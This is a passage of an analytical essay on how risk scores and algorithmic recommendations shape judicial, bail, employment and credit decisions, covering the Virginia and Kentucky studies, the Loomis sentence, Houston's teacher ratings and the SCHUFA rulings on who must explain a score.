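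A judge who spares a 20-year-old despite a high score can give a respectable reason, but no judge could defend the extra severity towards Black offenders, and few would admit to it. Both are uses of discretion, so a departure from the score shows that the judge did not simply obey it, but does not show that the judge's reasons were good.

The working paper found no clear statewide change in racial disparities. But in the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders. This was partly because Black offenders had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white offenders than with high-scoring Black offenders.

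If judges had followed the tool completely, the incarceration rate for offenders under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for older offenders, according to a simulation in the working paper. The actual relative rise was 4 points. The published article adds that strict adherence would have incarcerated fewer people overall but lengthened sentences for the young. As a group, Virginia's judges were evidently not deferring to the tool. They let it influence them but resisted it most where it conflicted with a traditional view of what young offenders deserve.

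The tool's influence also faded. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges spared incarceration fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Judges may have forgotten their training or decided that the tool was not much use. One judge likened using it to going to a psychic. In a survey that the working paper cites, about half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the results, while 38% said they relied primarily on their own experience.

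A Virginia judge's claim that a score made no difference therefore deserved more belief in 2012 than in 2003, even if judges were equally sincere in both years.

### The trial in Dane County

Comparisons over time always leave some doubt about what else changed. A randomised trial avoids most of this doubt. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first one to test a risk score on real judicial decisions, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It used the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool based on nine facts. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported on the trial in 2023, and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed it further in 2025. In each of the 1,891 cases, the court had to choose between release on a signed promise to return, a small cash bail and a large one.

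When the assessment was available, the decision matched its recommendation 70% of the time. But the assessment did not significantly change how often the court was lenient with people who went on to reoffend, or strict with people who did not. The result was the same across gender and race.

An agreement rate of 70% may sound like heavy reliance, but it includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision anyway. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, separate the two in a model of how judges respond to recommendations. Let a be the share of cases in which the judge's own decision would match the recommendation, and let J be the probability that the judge gives way when the two differ. Then:

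agreement = a + (1 − a) × J

Two judges can both agree with the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases but differ in how much it influences them. If the first judge would have agreed in 70% of cases anyway, J is 0 and the recommendation never changed a decision. If the second would have agreed in only 40%, J is 0.5, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This means the second judge gives way in half of all disagreements.

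The null result also leaves open whether individual decisions changed, because it concerns only the total number of mistakes. A score that corrected 30 decisions and introduced mistakes in 30 others would leave that total unchanged, even though 60 people would receive different decisions.

The trial also cannot rule out a small effect on mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the trial reasonably large and say that the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. With roughly 945 cases in each group, the margin of error for a difference between the groups would be about 4 percentage points either way, so a real change of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected.

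Raji and Liu raise a more serious problem. The trial had only one judge, who saw the assessment only in even-numbered cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score in every other case may start to ignore it. A judge may also notice which facts produce a high score and apply the same pattern in odd-numbered cases. Either habit would make the two groups of decisions more alike, so the trial would understate the effect the tool could have if judges saw it in every case.

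This judge may also have had good reason to resist the tool's recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool alone would have led to more mistakes than the judge's decisions did, and to unnecessarily harsh use of cash bail.

### New recommendations for the same scores

Courts often adopt risk scores, which estimate what a defendant will do, together with recommendations for what the judge should do. This makes it hard to separate their effects. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a place where the recommendations were introduced after the scores.

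In Kentucky, a court officer calls a judge within a day of an arrest and describes the case. The judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. In early 2011, the officer could mention the defendant's risk level, which was low for a score of 0 to 5, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24. From 8 June that year, a law recommended release without money bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The law did not change how officers calculated the scores, and it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

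The legislature was asking judges for a big change. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. A cut-off that matched their existing practice would have been about 4 instead of 14. The new cut-off was a political decision about how many people should go free.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of release without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%. The rate did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants.

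To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the line between scores of 13 and 14. Even before the law, defendants just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, because they had the milder label and fewer of them had an earlier felony conviction. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. Since the other differences at the line had not changed, the additional 6.2 points should be due to the recommendation. That is an increase of nearly 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

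The law also made officers mention the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might come from judges who were hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using the levels, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Being labeled low rather than moderate risk raised leniency by 7.9 points before the law and by 9.9 points after it. The ratio is 0.8, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30–40%.

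Albright also looked at people arrested for a minor offence who had no risk factors. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though a judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low risk.

### Less blame for the same mistake

If most judges already knew the risk levels, a recommendation based on those levels should have told them little new. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judges. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have behaved well.

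In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when:

P(misconduct) × cost of blame > P(detention) × cost of detaining

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again after release on lenient terms. P(detention) is the chance that a defendant who must pay to be released will stay in jail. The judge bears both costs.

Suppose a judge puts the chance of misconduct at 20% and the harm to herself from being blamed for it at 10 (the numbers are invented). Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, and jailing him would do the judge a harm of 3. The expected harm from blame is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than the expected harm from jailing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the judge demands money. Now the legislature recommends release. If something goes wrong, the judge can say that she followed the state's own policy, and the harm from blame falls to 6.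 She still puts the risk at 20%, but the expected harm from blame is now 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is less than 1.5, so she releases the defendant.

Albright's results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because the court records do not show what the judges feared. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason, even a short one, many times a week. Some may also have changed their beliefs. The label "moderate" did not come with a percentage, so a recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants might have suggested that they were safer than the judge had thought. Such a change is less plausible for people with no risk factors.

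Other evidence gives some support to the blame explanation. Many of the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said they suffered more for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have. Several said a low score would make them more comfortable with a lenient sentence, because they could point to it as a second opinion. Stevenson and Doleac think this may be why sentences for rape fell. The score gave no percentage, so judges could hardly have learned from it that such offenders were less dangerous in general, but they could cite it to defend leniency in a kind of case where leniency can end a career. In California, for example, voters recalled Judge Aaron Persky after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault.

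A high score can expose a judge who releases the defendant to criticism, because a journalist or an election opponent may later find that the judge ignored a written warning. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

Elections provide a further test because they change how much judges have to fear from criticism without changing the defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little, so the judges do not seem to have been using the algorithm more skilfully. They may have followed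 it to protect themselves from criticism, or they may have wanted to look tough on crime and seen high-risk defendants as the obvious people to detain. Either way, their decisions changed for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the defendants were.

### How good the overrides are

To show independence, a judge might point to a record of overriding the tool, and many judges have one. Even after the Kentucky law, judges required money bail or ordered detention in about half of the cases where it recommended release without money bail.

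How often judges override a tool does not show whether they override it well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared each bail judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Matching the release rates meant that a judge would not look less accurate just for preferring to release more people. Nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

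About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by overriding the algorithm at random, while about 10% did better than the algorithm.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who were similar on the recorded facts. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

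These results do not apply directly to sentencing. The law in that city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that increases misconduct is a mistake. But a Virginia judge who is lenient with a young offender may accept a higher risk to make the sentence fairer.

Judges who override a tool badly are still exercising judgement, so they have not handed the decision over to it. They may be easier to hold to account than judges who follow the tool, because the mistake is clearly their own. But frequent disagreement with the score is a weak defence of any particular decision, because it doesn't show that the judge disagreed for a good reason, or that the judge was independent in the cases where they agreed.

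### Small average effects and single cases

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found no sign that judges generally rely on the tools too much. These conclusions fairly describe the findings from Virginia and Dane County, but they rest on a small number of good studies, nearly all of them American. The reviewers searched selectively and warn that they may have missed relevant work. Their references do not include Albright's study, which found one of the larger effects.

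They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that risk tools reduced incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That effect would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%, which is not obviously modest. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Even if the typical effect is small, a judge cannot cite it to show that a score did nothing in a particular case. The average effect on sentence length is:

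average effect = total of (sentence with score − sentence without score) / number of defendants

Increases and reductions cancel out in this total. If a score leads judges to add six months to ten sentences in a hundred and take six months off ten others, the average effect is zero, even though 20 sentences have changed. Virginia's results for nonviolent offenders look a little like this. In such an average, a six-month reduction for another offender would cancel out Paul Zilly's extra six months.

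When judges choose between prison and freedom, the average effect of a score puts only loose limits on how many defendants it affects. Suppose that 70 defendants in a hundred would go to prison without a score and 76 go to prison with it. At least six people must have gone to prison because of the score. But the same average increase is possible if as many as 30 did, which would mean that everyone who would otherwise have gone free was imprisoned and 24 of the original 70 went free.

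Even a large average effect does not show whether the recommendation changed a particular decision. Near the Kentucky cut-off, the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail from about 16% to between 21% and 22%. If the recommendation never made a judge harsher, between 22% and 28% of the people released under it would not have been released on those terms without it. A judge who always said "I would have done the same anyway" would be wrong in about a quarter of these cases.

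A court needs this sort of starting probability to weigh a judge's assurance. A figure for the same judge and the same kind of case would be better still, but there is none for Scott Horne and COMPAS. The Virginia results do suggest that a claim about the exact length of a sentence needs more evidence than a claim that the offender would have been locked up, because it is much harder to be sure of. Most of Virginia's eligible offenders were going to jail or prison with or without a tick, so a judge who said "I would have locked this person up anyway" would usually have been right.

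### Independent beliefs and independent decisions

Horne said that COMPAS only corroborated what the offence and the record had already shown about Loomis's risk. That may be true, but a high score can affect the sentence without changing the judge's estimate of risk, if the judge would find a lenient sentence harder to defend with that score on file.

Nothing in the record shows that Horne thought this way. But Wisconsin elects its trial judges, and if he had given Loomis a short sentence and Loomis had then shot someone, the three high scores in the presentence report would have been embarrassing. If Horne was right that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores, they did not influence it in this way. However, the reason he gave doesn't rule out that influence, because he mentioned only what the other evidence showed about risk.

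A judge can choose a sentence out of fear of blame, but that fear doesn't justify the sentence. No judge could decently tell a defendant, "I have added a year in case someone criticises me later." The judge has to give some other reason in court, and can usually find one in the defendant's record. The judge is still responsible for the sentence, and arguably more responsible than one who was influenced by a score without noticing, because a judge who acts out of self-protection is acting for a reason. This leaves open whether hiding behind a tool is also a separate moral wrong.

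Protection from blame can also make a judge more independent. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant with a 20% risk should be released, but has been detaining such people for fear of the headlines. Once the legislature recommends release, the judge starts letting them go. These decisions follow the judge's own view of the case more closely than the earlier ones did. The judge could not truthfully say that the recommendation made no difference, but could defend every release on its merits.

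Judges could help to distinguish these possibilities by recording their estimate of the risk separately from the sentence, before and after seeing the score. If the estimate rises from 40% to 60% and the sentence becomes longer, the score has probably changed the judge's mind about the defendant. A judge who lengthens the sentence while still estimating the risk at 40% needs to explain what else the score changed. A judge who wrote a provisional sentence in a sealed note would still be under pressure, knowing that a high score might soon be added to the file. To claim full independence, a judge would have to be confident of reaching the same decision even if nobody else could ever learn the score.

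## The Houston teacher dismissals: using a score to avoid answering for a decision

A judge who cites a score for protection can still give the defendant real reasons for the sentence. A school district in Houston, Texas, however, pushed teachers out of their jobs largely because of a score that it could not explain or check. Rubel and colleagues argue from this case that using a tool to avoid answering for a decision is a distinct moral wrong, which they call agency laundering. They conclude that the Loomis sentence was not an example of it.

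### A score that nobody in Houston could check

In 2011 the Houston Independent School District began rating teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. It bought the ratings from a private company, SAS, whose software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described the method in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). The company divided each teacher's score by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the score is:

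teacher gain index = value-added score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. Because the formula divides by the standard error, the index depends on the uncertainty of the estimate as well as on how far the pupils fell behind. In an invented example, two teachers' pupils both fall 3 points short of the average, but the standard error is 1.2 for one teacher and 2 for the other. Their indexes are −2.5 and −1.5, so only the first teacher lands in the lowest category.

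Pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district also made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It judged principals partly by whether the district met that goal. In each school year from 2011 to 2014, it "exited" 20% to 25% of the teachers rated ineffective. Few of the departures seem to have been formal dismissals. The teachers' union identified 12 members whose permanent contracts the district had moved to end because of low scores, and all of them resigned, retired or took another post before any termination proceedings.

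A teacher who doubted a score could do very little about it. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert witness had far more access than any teacher and still could not reproduce the scores. Finding a mistake would not have helped much either, because the district said that correcting one teacher's data would mean paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. According to the American Federation of Teachers, Daniel Santos, a teacher who had won awards for his work, was rated ineffective. He had no way to find out whether the rating was wrong, and his awards do not prove that it was.

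### What the federal court held

The union and nine teachers sued in 2014, arguing, among other things, that the district was violating procedural due process. Before a public employer takes away a legally protected job, it must explain why in enough detail for the employee to point out any error.

Smith agreed that the evidence supported this claim. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine. The urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeal court ruled this was unfair. Smith thought the teachers had a better case in one respect, because a drug test looks for a physical substance by a well-established method, while "effectiveness" is intangible and experts disagree about how to measure it. He did not think SAS had to reveal its secrets, but if the district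 could not explain the scores, it had to stop using them for such important decisions.

The district replied that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer was free to disregard it. Smith wrote that, given the district's policies and targets, "it beggars belief" that an officer would do so. The district's position was a little better than this suggests, since it kept at least three-quarters of the teachers it rated ineffective. But the score may still have been decisive for those who had to leave. Smith looked at the pressures on the people making the decisions, whereas the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on Horne's own account of how he had used COMPAS.

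Smith allowed only the due process claim to go to trial. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were too poor a measure to be rational. The Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", he wrote, and the teachers' own expert had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The two sides settled in October 2017, before any trial. Education Week (2017) noted that the district itself had been unable to see how SAS calculated the scores.

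### What agency laundering is

Money launderers mix illegal cash with the income of a legitimate business so that nobody can tell where it came from. Rubel and colleagues think people can obscure the source of a decision in a similar way. By their definition, a person or institution launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. It ensures that something else, such as a tool or a committee, is among the causes of what happens in that area.
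3. It attributes morally relevant qualities to that tool or committee, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, it fails to give an adequate account of outcomes for which it is responsible.

Their main illustration is a head of department who appoints a committee because she knows it will vote to abolish a subject. She lets her colleagues believe that the committee will weigh the evidence and might surprise her. Abolishing the subject may well be right, but she still wrongs her colleagues, because they will ask about the committee's reasons and never learn that they should ask about hers.

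In a variation, the head of department also wants to abolish the subject and knows any committee would agree, but she appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. The committee votes the same way. This time she only has to explain why she left the decision to a committee, and she can do that honestly, so she has not laundered her agency.

The definition also distinguishes two ways the taxi company Uber has encouraged its drivers to work. One is to tell drivers that they are close to their earnings goal for the day. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering, because the company's purpose is obvious. The other is to predict that fares will soon rise in some part of town. Drivers who go there may find that fares are back to normal because so many others have done the same. Uber's former chief executive said that the market set the price, but Uber had designed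 the pricing system and sent the drivers there.

### Whether Houston laundered its agency

Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district met all five conditions. It was responsible for hiring and firing, it used the score in those decisions, and it vouched for the score's reliability. It stressed that the software measured pupils' progress, which obscured that the district was removing teachers for results they did not control. It then told these teachers that they were ineffective, which Rubel and colleagues think was probably untrue.

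That last claim goes too far. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2020) cites the American Statistical Association's warning that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. But a value-added model is meant to separate the teacher's contribution from everything else, and a small contribution can still be measurable. The evidence from Houston shows that nobody there could tell which low ratings were wrong. This makes the district's account of its decisions inadequate, even though the evidence does not show that most of the low ratings were wrong.

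It is less clear that the district obscured its own role. Its policy named low scores as a ground for ending a contract, and its board set a numerical target. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe an agency that openly adopts a tool like COMPAS to make assessments less arbitrary, and admits that the tool is biased. They argue that this agency, like the head of department who believes in committees, has to justify its decision to adopt the tool but does not hide that decision. The district could describe its own use of scores in much the same way.

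Houston differed from the agency in the example in how it answered the people affected. It insisted that its tool was reliable. When a teacher asked why she had received a low score, the district could only refer her to a calculation that it did not understand. In court it described the score as one factor among several, although its policy defined an ineffective teacher by that score. So the charge of laundering fits what the district told teachers and the court better than it fits the decision to buy the software.

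*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a related practice, "value laundering", in which officials pass a contestable political choice through an opaque system so that it looks technical. Like the cut-off for a "high" risk score, Houston's cut-off of −2 was a contestable political choice, because it helped determine how many good teachers the district would risk losing in order to remove bad ones. The paper proposes that public agencies record how they made such choices, including the error rate they decided to accept.

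### The verdict on Loomis

Rubel and colleagues then apply the definition to the Loomis sentence. The trial court was responsible for the sentence, the score plausibly contributed to it, and by citing the score the judge implied that it was useful and fair. But they conclude that this was not laundering, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court requires other factors that independently support the sentence, so a judge cannot justify it by the score alone.

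They contrast this with a judge who thinks carefully about a case but writes only that she agrees with the COMPAS report. She would be laundering her agency, even if she had done the rest of her job properly, because she concealed her own judgement. Laundering is therefore different from abdication. A judge who announced that she always gives high scorers the longest sentence the law allows would be abdicating without hiding anything.

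The verdict rests largely on the wrong evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's rule may prevent later judges from laundering their agency, but the court made it nearly three years after Horne's decision, so it cannot show what he did. In their 2020 paper, Rubel and colleagues also cite the court's view that Horne made only limited use of the score. But that view depended heavily on Horne's assurance, and Rubel and colleagues accept that he may have been confabulating.

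The sentencing transcript is better evidence, and it mostly supports their conclusion. Horne gave his other reasons at length, openly mentioned the score and presented the sentence as his own decision, so a defendant who heard him would know to ask him to justify it.

Horne did not explain why the score deserved any weight. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter about the Loomis case, argues that no judge could have done so, because COMPAS is secret and judges who do not know the reasons for a prediction cannot tell how much it should count, however carefully they think about the case. That argument is a little too strong, since people sensibly rely on thermometers without knowing how they work. But a judge needs to know more than whether a tool is accurate, because secret weights make it hard to avoid counting the same criminal record twice, once in the score and once by the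 judge.

### Whether listing other reasons is enough

Even for later cases, the Wisconsin rule is a weak safeguard against judges using a score to avoid answering for a decision. A judge can satisfy the rule by listing reasons, and almost every file in which prison is a serious possibility contains a grave offence or a bad record to list.

Houston could have satisfied a similar rule. At least half of each appraisal was based on something other than pupils' performance, including a supervisor's rating of the teacher's classroom work. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align these ratings with the scores. The district denied it, and Smith found enough evidence on both sides to leave the matter open. If the teachers were right, a low score could have produced a poor classroom rating that then appeared in the file as a separate ground for dismissal. Anchoring could similarly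 pull a judge's view of the record toward a risk score, even if nobody told the judge to align the two.

A long list of reasons is also weak evidence of how many affected the decision. *Supervising Automated Decisions* describes a 1943 study in which the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared predictions of 162 new university students' grades. The university's counsellors could use interviews, personality tests and much else. Two facts, the student's rank at school and the result of an aptitude test, explained 31% of the variation in actual grades but 49% of the variation in the counsellors' predictions. The counsellors had given those two facts too much weight and made no systematic use of the rest. A judge with a thick file could easily do the same, although predicting grades is not much like sentencing.

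The best reply is that stated reasons bind a judge, whether or not they produced the decision. Once Horne had said that Loomis's record justified prison, Loomis could dispute the record, and an appeal court could reject the reason as improper. A later defendant with a better record could use Horne's words to argue for a shorter sentence. Horne amended his sentence in the prescription-drug case after one of his reasons for it proved wrong. The Houston teachers had no comparable stated reasons that they could dispute.

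This answers the charge of laundering well, because laundering prevents people from demanding an account of a decision, and the judge has given one. It helps a defendant less when their record really is bad and the score has added a year to their sentence. The judge's reasons will all survive an appeal, so the extra year will stand.

Someone could discover the extra year only by comparing the judge's stated reasons with the judge's other decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* recommends a similar check for AI systems in public agencies. Officials would compare the stated grounds for a decision with the evidence on file, and then with what the system did in similar cases. An appeal court could check a judge's decisions the same way. If the judge regularly gave shorter sentences to people with similar crimes and records but lower scores, the stated reasons were incomplete. But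 one judge may not have sentenced enough similar people for the comparison to mean much.

### The responsibility gap

An institution might also say that nobody is responsible for what its system did. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this could sometimes be true. Philosophers commonly hold people responsible only for what they controlled and could have known about (Blog of the APA, 2023). Some machines change their own rules as they learn, so their makers may not be able to control or predict what they do. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap. One of his examples is a toy that injures a child while learning to find its way around a new home.

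Rubel and colleagues reply that one should also look at what people did before the accident. If the manufacturer sold the toy without properly testing whether it could knock a child over, it has to answer for that decision, even if nobody could have predicted the particular accident. If it says that the learning process was too opaque for anyone to foresee an injury, it draws attention away from its failure to test the toy. Claiming a responsibility gap can therefore be a form of laundering. In the 2021 version, they add that someone might set up an unpredictable system precisely to avoid answering for it later. They leave open whether genuine gaps exist.

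Neither Houston's scores nor COMPAS created the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described, because the programs were secret but could still be controlled. People at SAS wrote the equations and could have explained them. The district agreed to use scores it could not inspect. When a company keeps a formula secret, the company and its customers have more to answer for.

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. A Houston hearing officer who approved a dismissal might have been one, because the officer might have been formally free to disregard the score but under pressure not to. Blaming only the officer would protect the board that created the pressure. Horne has no such excuse, because nobody had set him a target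 for imprisoning people with high scores.

Some recent writers worry that people will shift blame by treating AI systems as responsible agents. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) warns that granting AI legal personhood would formalise "responsibility laundering" by letting people say that the system did it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistake a system for a moral agent. Houston could shift blame to the score without anyone making that mistake, because it presented the score as a measurement, and people do not usually ask for a measurement to be justified.

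### Laundering without meaning to

In the example, the head of department schemes to get her way, but Houston's officials may have sincerely believed in the scores. Rubel and colleagues say their definition seems to allow unintentional laundering, though they leave open how serious it would be. Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, argues that laundering can happen innocently. Someone who tries to explain an opaque system in simple terms may talk as if the system had made the decision itself. The person affected is then less likely to seek redress from whoever used the system. A well-meaning judge who told a defendant "COMPAS decided that you are dangerous" could have this effect.

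The defendant is just as badly off whether or not the judge meant to avoid answering for the decision, which is a reason to count unintended cases. But the wider definition weakens the accusation. The judge has only been careless with words, unlike the scheming head of department, who deceives her colleagues. "Laundering" is a harsh name for carelessness, since people who unknowingly handle stolen money are not ordinarily money launderers.

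The definition also depends on what counts as an adequate account, which is much of what people disagree about in the Loomis case. Horne's account was adequate by the Wisconsin majority's standard but not by Justice Abrahamson's, which would have required him to explain his use of the score as well. Even by her standard, he laundered his agency only if he also used the score to obscure his own part in the sentence, and the transcript gives little sign of that.

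## The SCHUFA ruling: whether those who produce scores share responsibility

Even under Abrahamson's stricter standard, Horne could not have explained the secret formula behind Loomis's score. The developer could have explained it but had no duty to, because it had not made the sentencing decision. A German woman had a similar problem when a lender refused her a loan. In her case, the EU's highest court placed a duty to explain on the company that had produced her score.

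### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks, landlords and others how likely people are to pay what they owe. Like COMPAS, it compares each person with a group of people who share recorded characteristics. The woman, whom the court papers call OQ, asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the facts behind the score or how much each one counted. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

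OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse, who found no proven breach, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows some exceptions and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. On the obvious reading, the bank makes the decision, and SCHUFA only calculates a number beforehand.

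The CJEU held in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. Its effect on applicants was significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

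The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If SCHUFA's calculation only prepared the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She might be able to demand one from the bank, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary by a Berlin lawyer, calls the old arrangement organised irresponsibility, because the bank pointed to SCHUFA and SCHUFA pointed back to the bank.

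The ruling does not relieve the bank of any responsibility. Thinking that SCHUFA's duty reduces the bank's would be the pie fallacy, which treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. SCHUFA also remains responsible even though the bank later makes a separate decision, which seems right where that decision is as predictable as the Wiesbaden court found.

The ruling awkwardly makes SCHUFA's duties depend partly on how its customers use its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. The same number could therefore be a decision when one bank treats it as final and only information when another weighs it against the applicant's salary. But a supplier can find out how its customers use its product, and it bears more responsibility once it knows.

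### Proving that the score was decisive

German courts soon disagreed about how much a score had to influence a lender, and who had to prove it. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, some lower courts presumed this influence because of SCHUFA's central place in the credit market. The regional court in Bayreuth awarded a claimant €3,000, partly because SCHUFA had failed to rebut that presumption. Higher courts wanted proof that the score had determined the particular refusal.

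The higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) held that a score is not a decision if the lender receives it as one criterion among several and is genuinely free to depart from it. This resembles the Wisconsin rule, which lets a judge consider a score as long as it does not determine the sentence. Both rules focus on the person who makes the final decision. If that person was free to disagree with the score, its producer owes no special explanation, even if nearly everyone who is free to disagree follows it.

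In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a middle position. Claimants must still show that the score was decisive, but dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court will presume it was if they show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and an unfavourable decision soon followed. SCHUFA can rebut this presumption (*Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, 2026). Hubrig welcomes the rule because a rejected customer cannot see a bank's internal files, but she objects that people can learn how SCHUFA weighs their data only after the score has harmed them.

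A German law due to take effect on 20 November 2026 may change this. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) says the law will require SCHUFA to explain its methods whether or not the person has lost a contract. Hubrig expects less from the law because she thinks it keeps the requirement that the score be decisive. Austria's highest administrative court also requires an actual decision with actual effects, and it faulted a lower court for making no findings on either (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

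A presumption of influence would have helped Loomis, because the state would have had to show that the score was not decisive instead of pointing to Horne's assurance. But the presumption suits consumer loans better than sentencing. If banks refuse almost everyone with a low score, a court that presumes the score was decisive will usually be right. Virginia's judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to spare someone jail or prison, so the same presumption would often be wrong there. Even if the GDPR governed criminal courts, the CJEU's test would fit a court whose judges routinely imprisoned everyone with a high score, but it probably would not cover most sentencing scores. A separate EU directive, with a similar ban on fully automated decisions, covers criminal justice.

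An Austrian dispute over software that sorted job seekers shows why a formal freedom to disagree may be a weak safeguard. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) recounts that opponents of the system accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to the job centre's counsellors. But they argued that the guidelines did not bind the job centre and that nobody could check whether counsellors followed them. In some cases the decision might therefore rest on the profile alone. A judge's freedom to ignore a risk score is more secure because the law protects it, but it is just as hard for outsiders to tell whether the judge has exercised that freedom.

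### What the producer must explain

A duty to explain a score does little for the person scored if the producer can answer in generalities. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) concerned a mobile phone company in Austria that refused a customer a contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and a complicated formula alone is not enough. Showing how the result would have changed if some of the facts had been different can help. This uses the but-for test again, this time on the facts behind the score.

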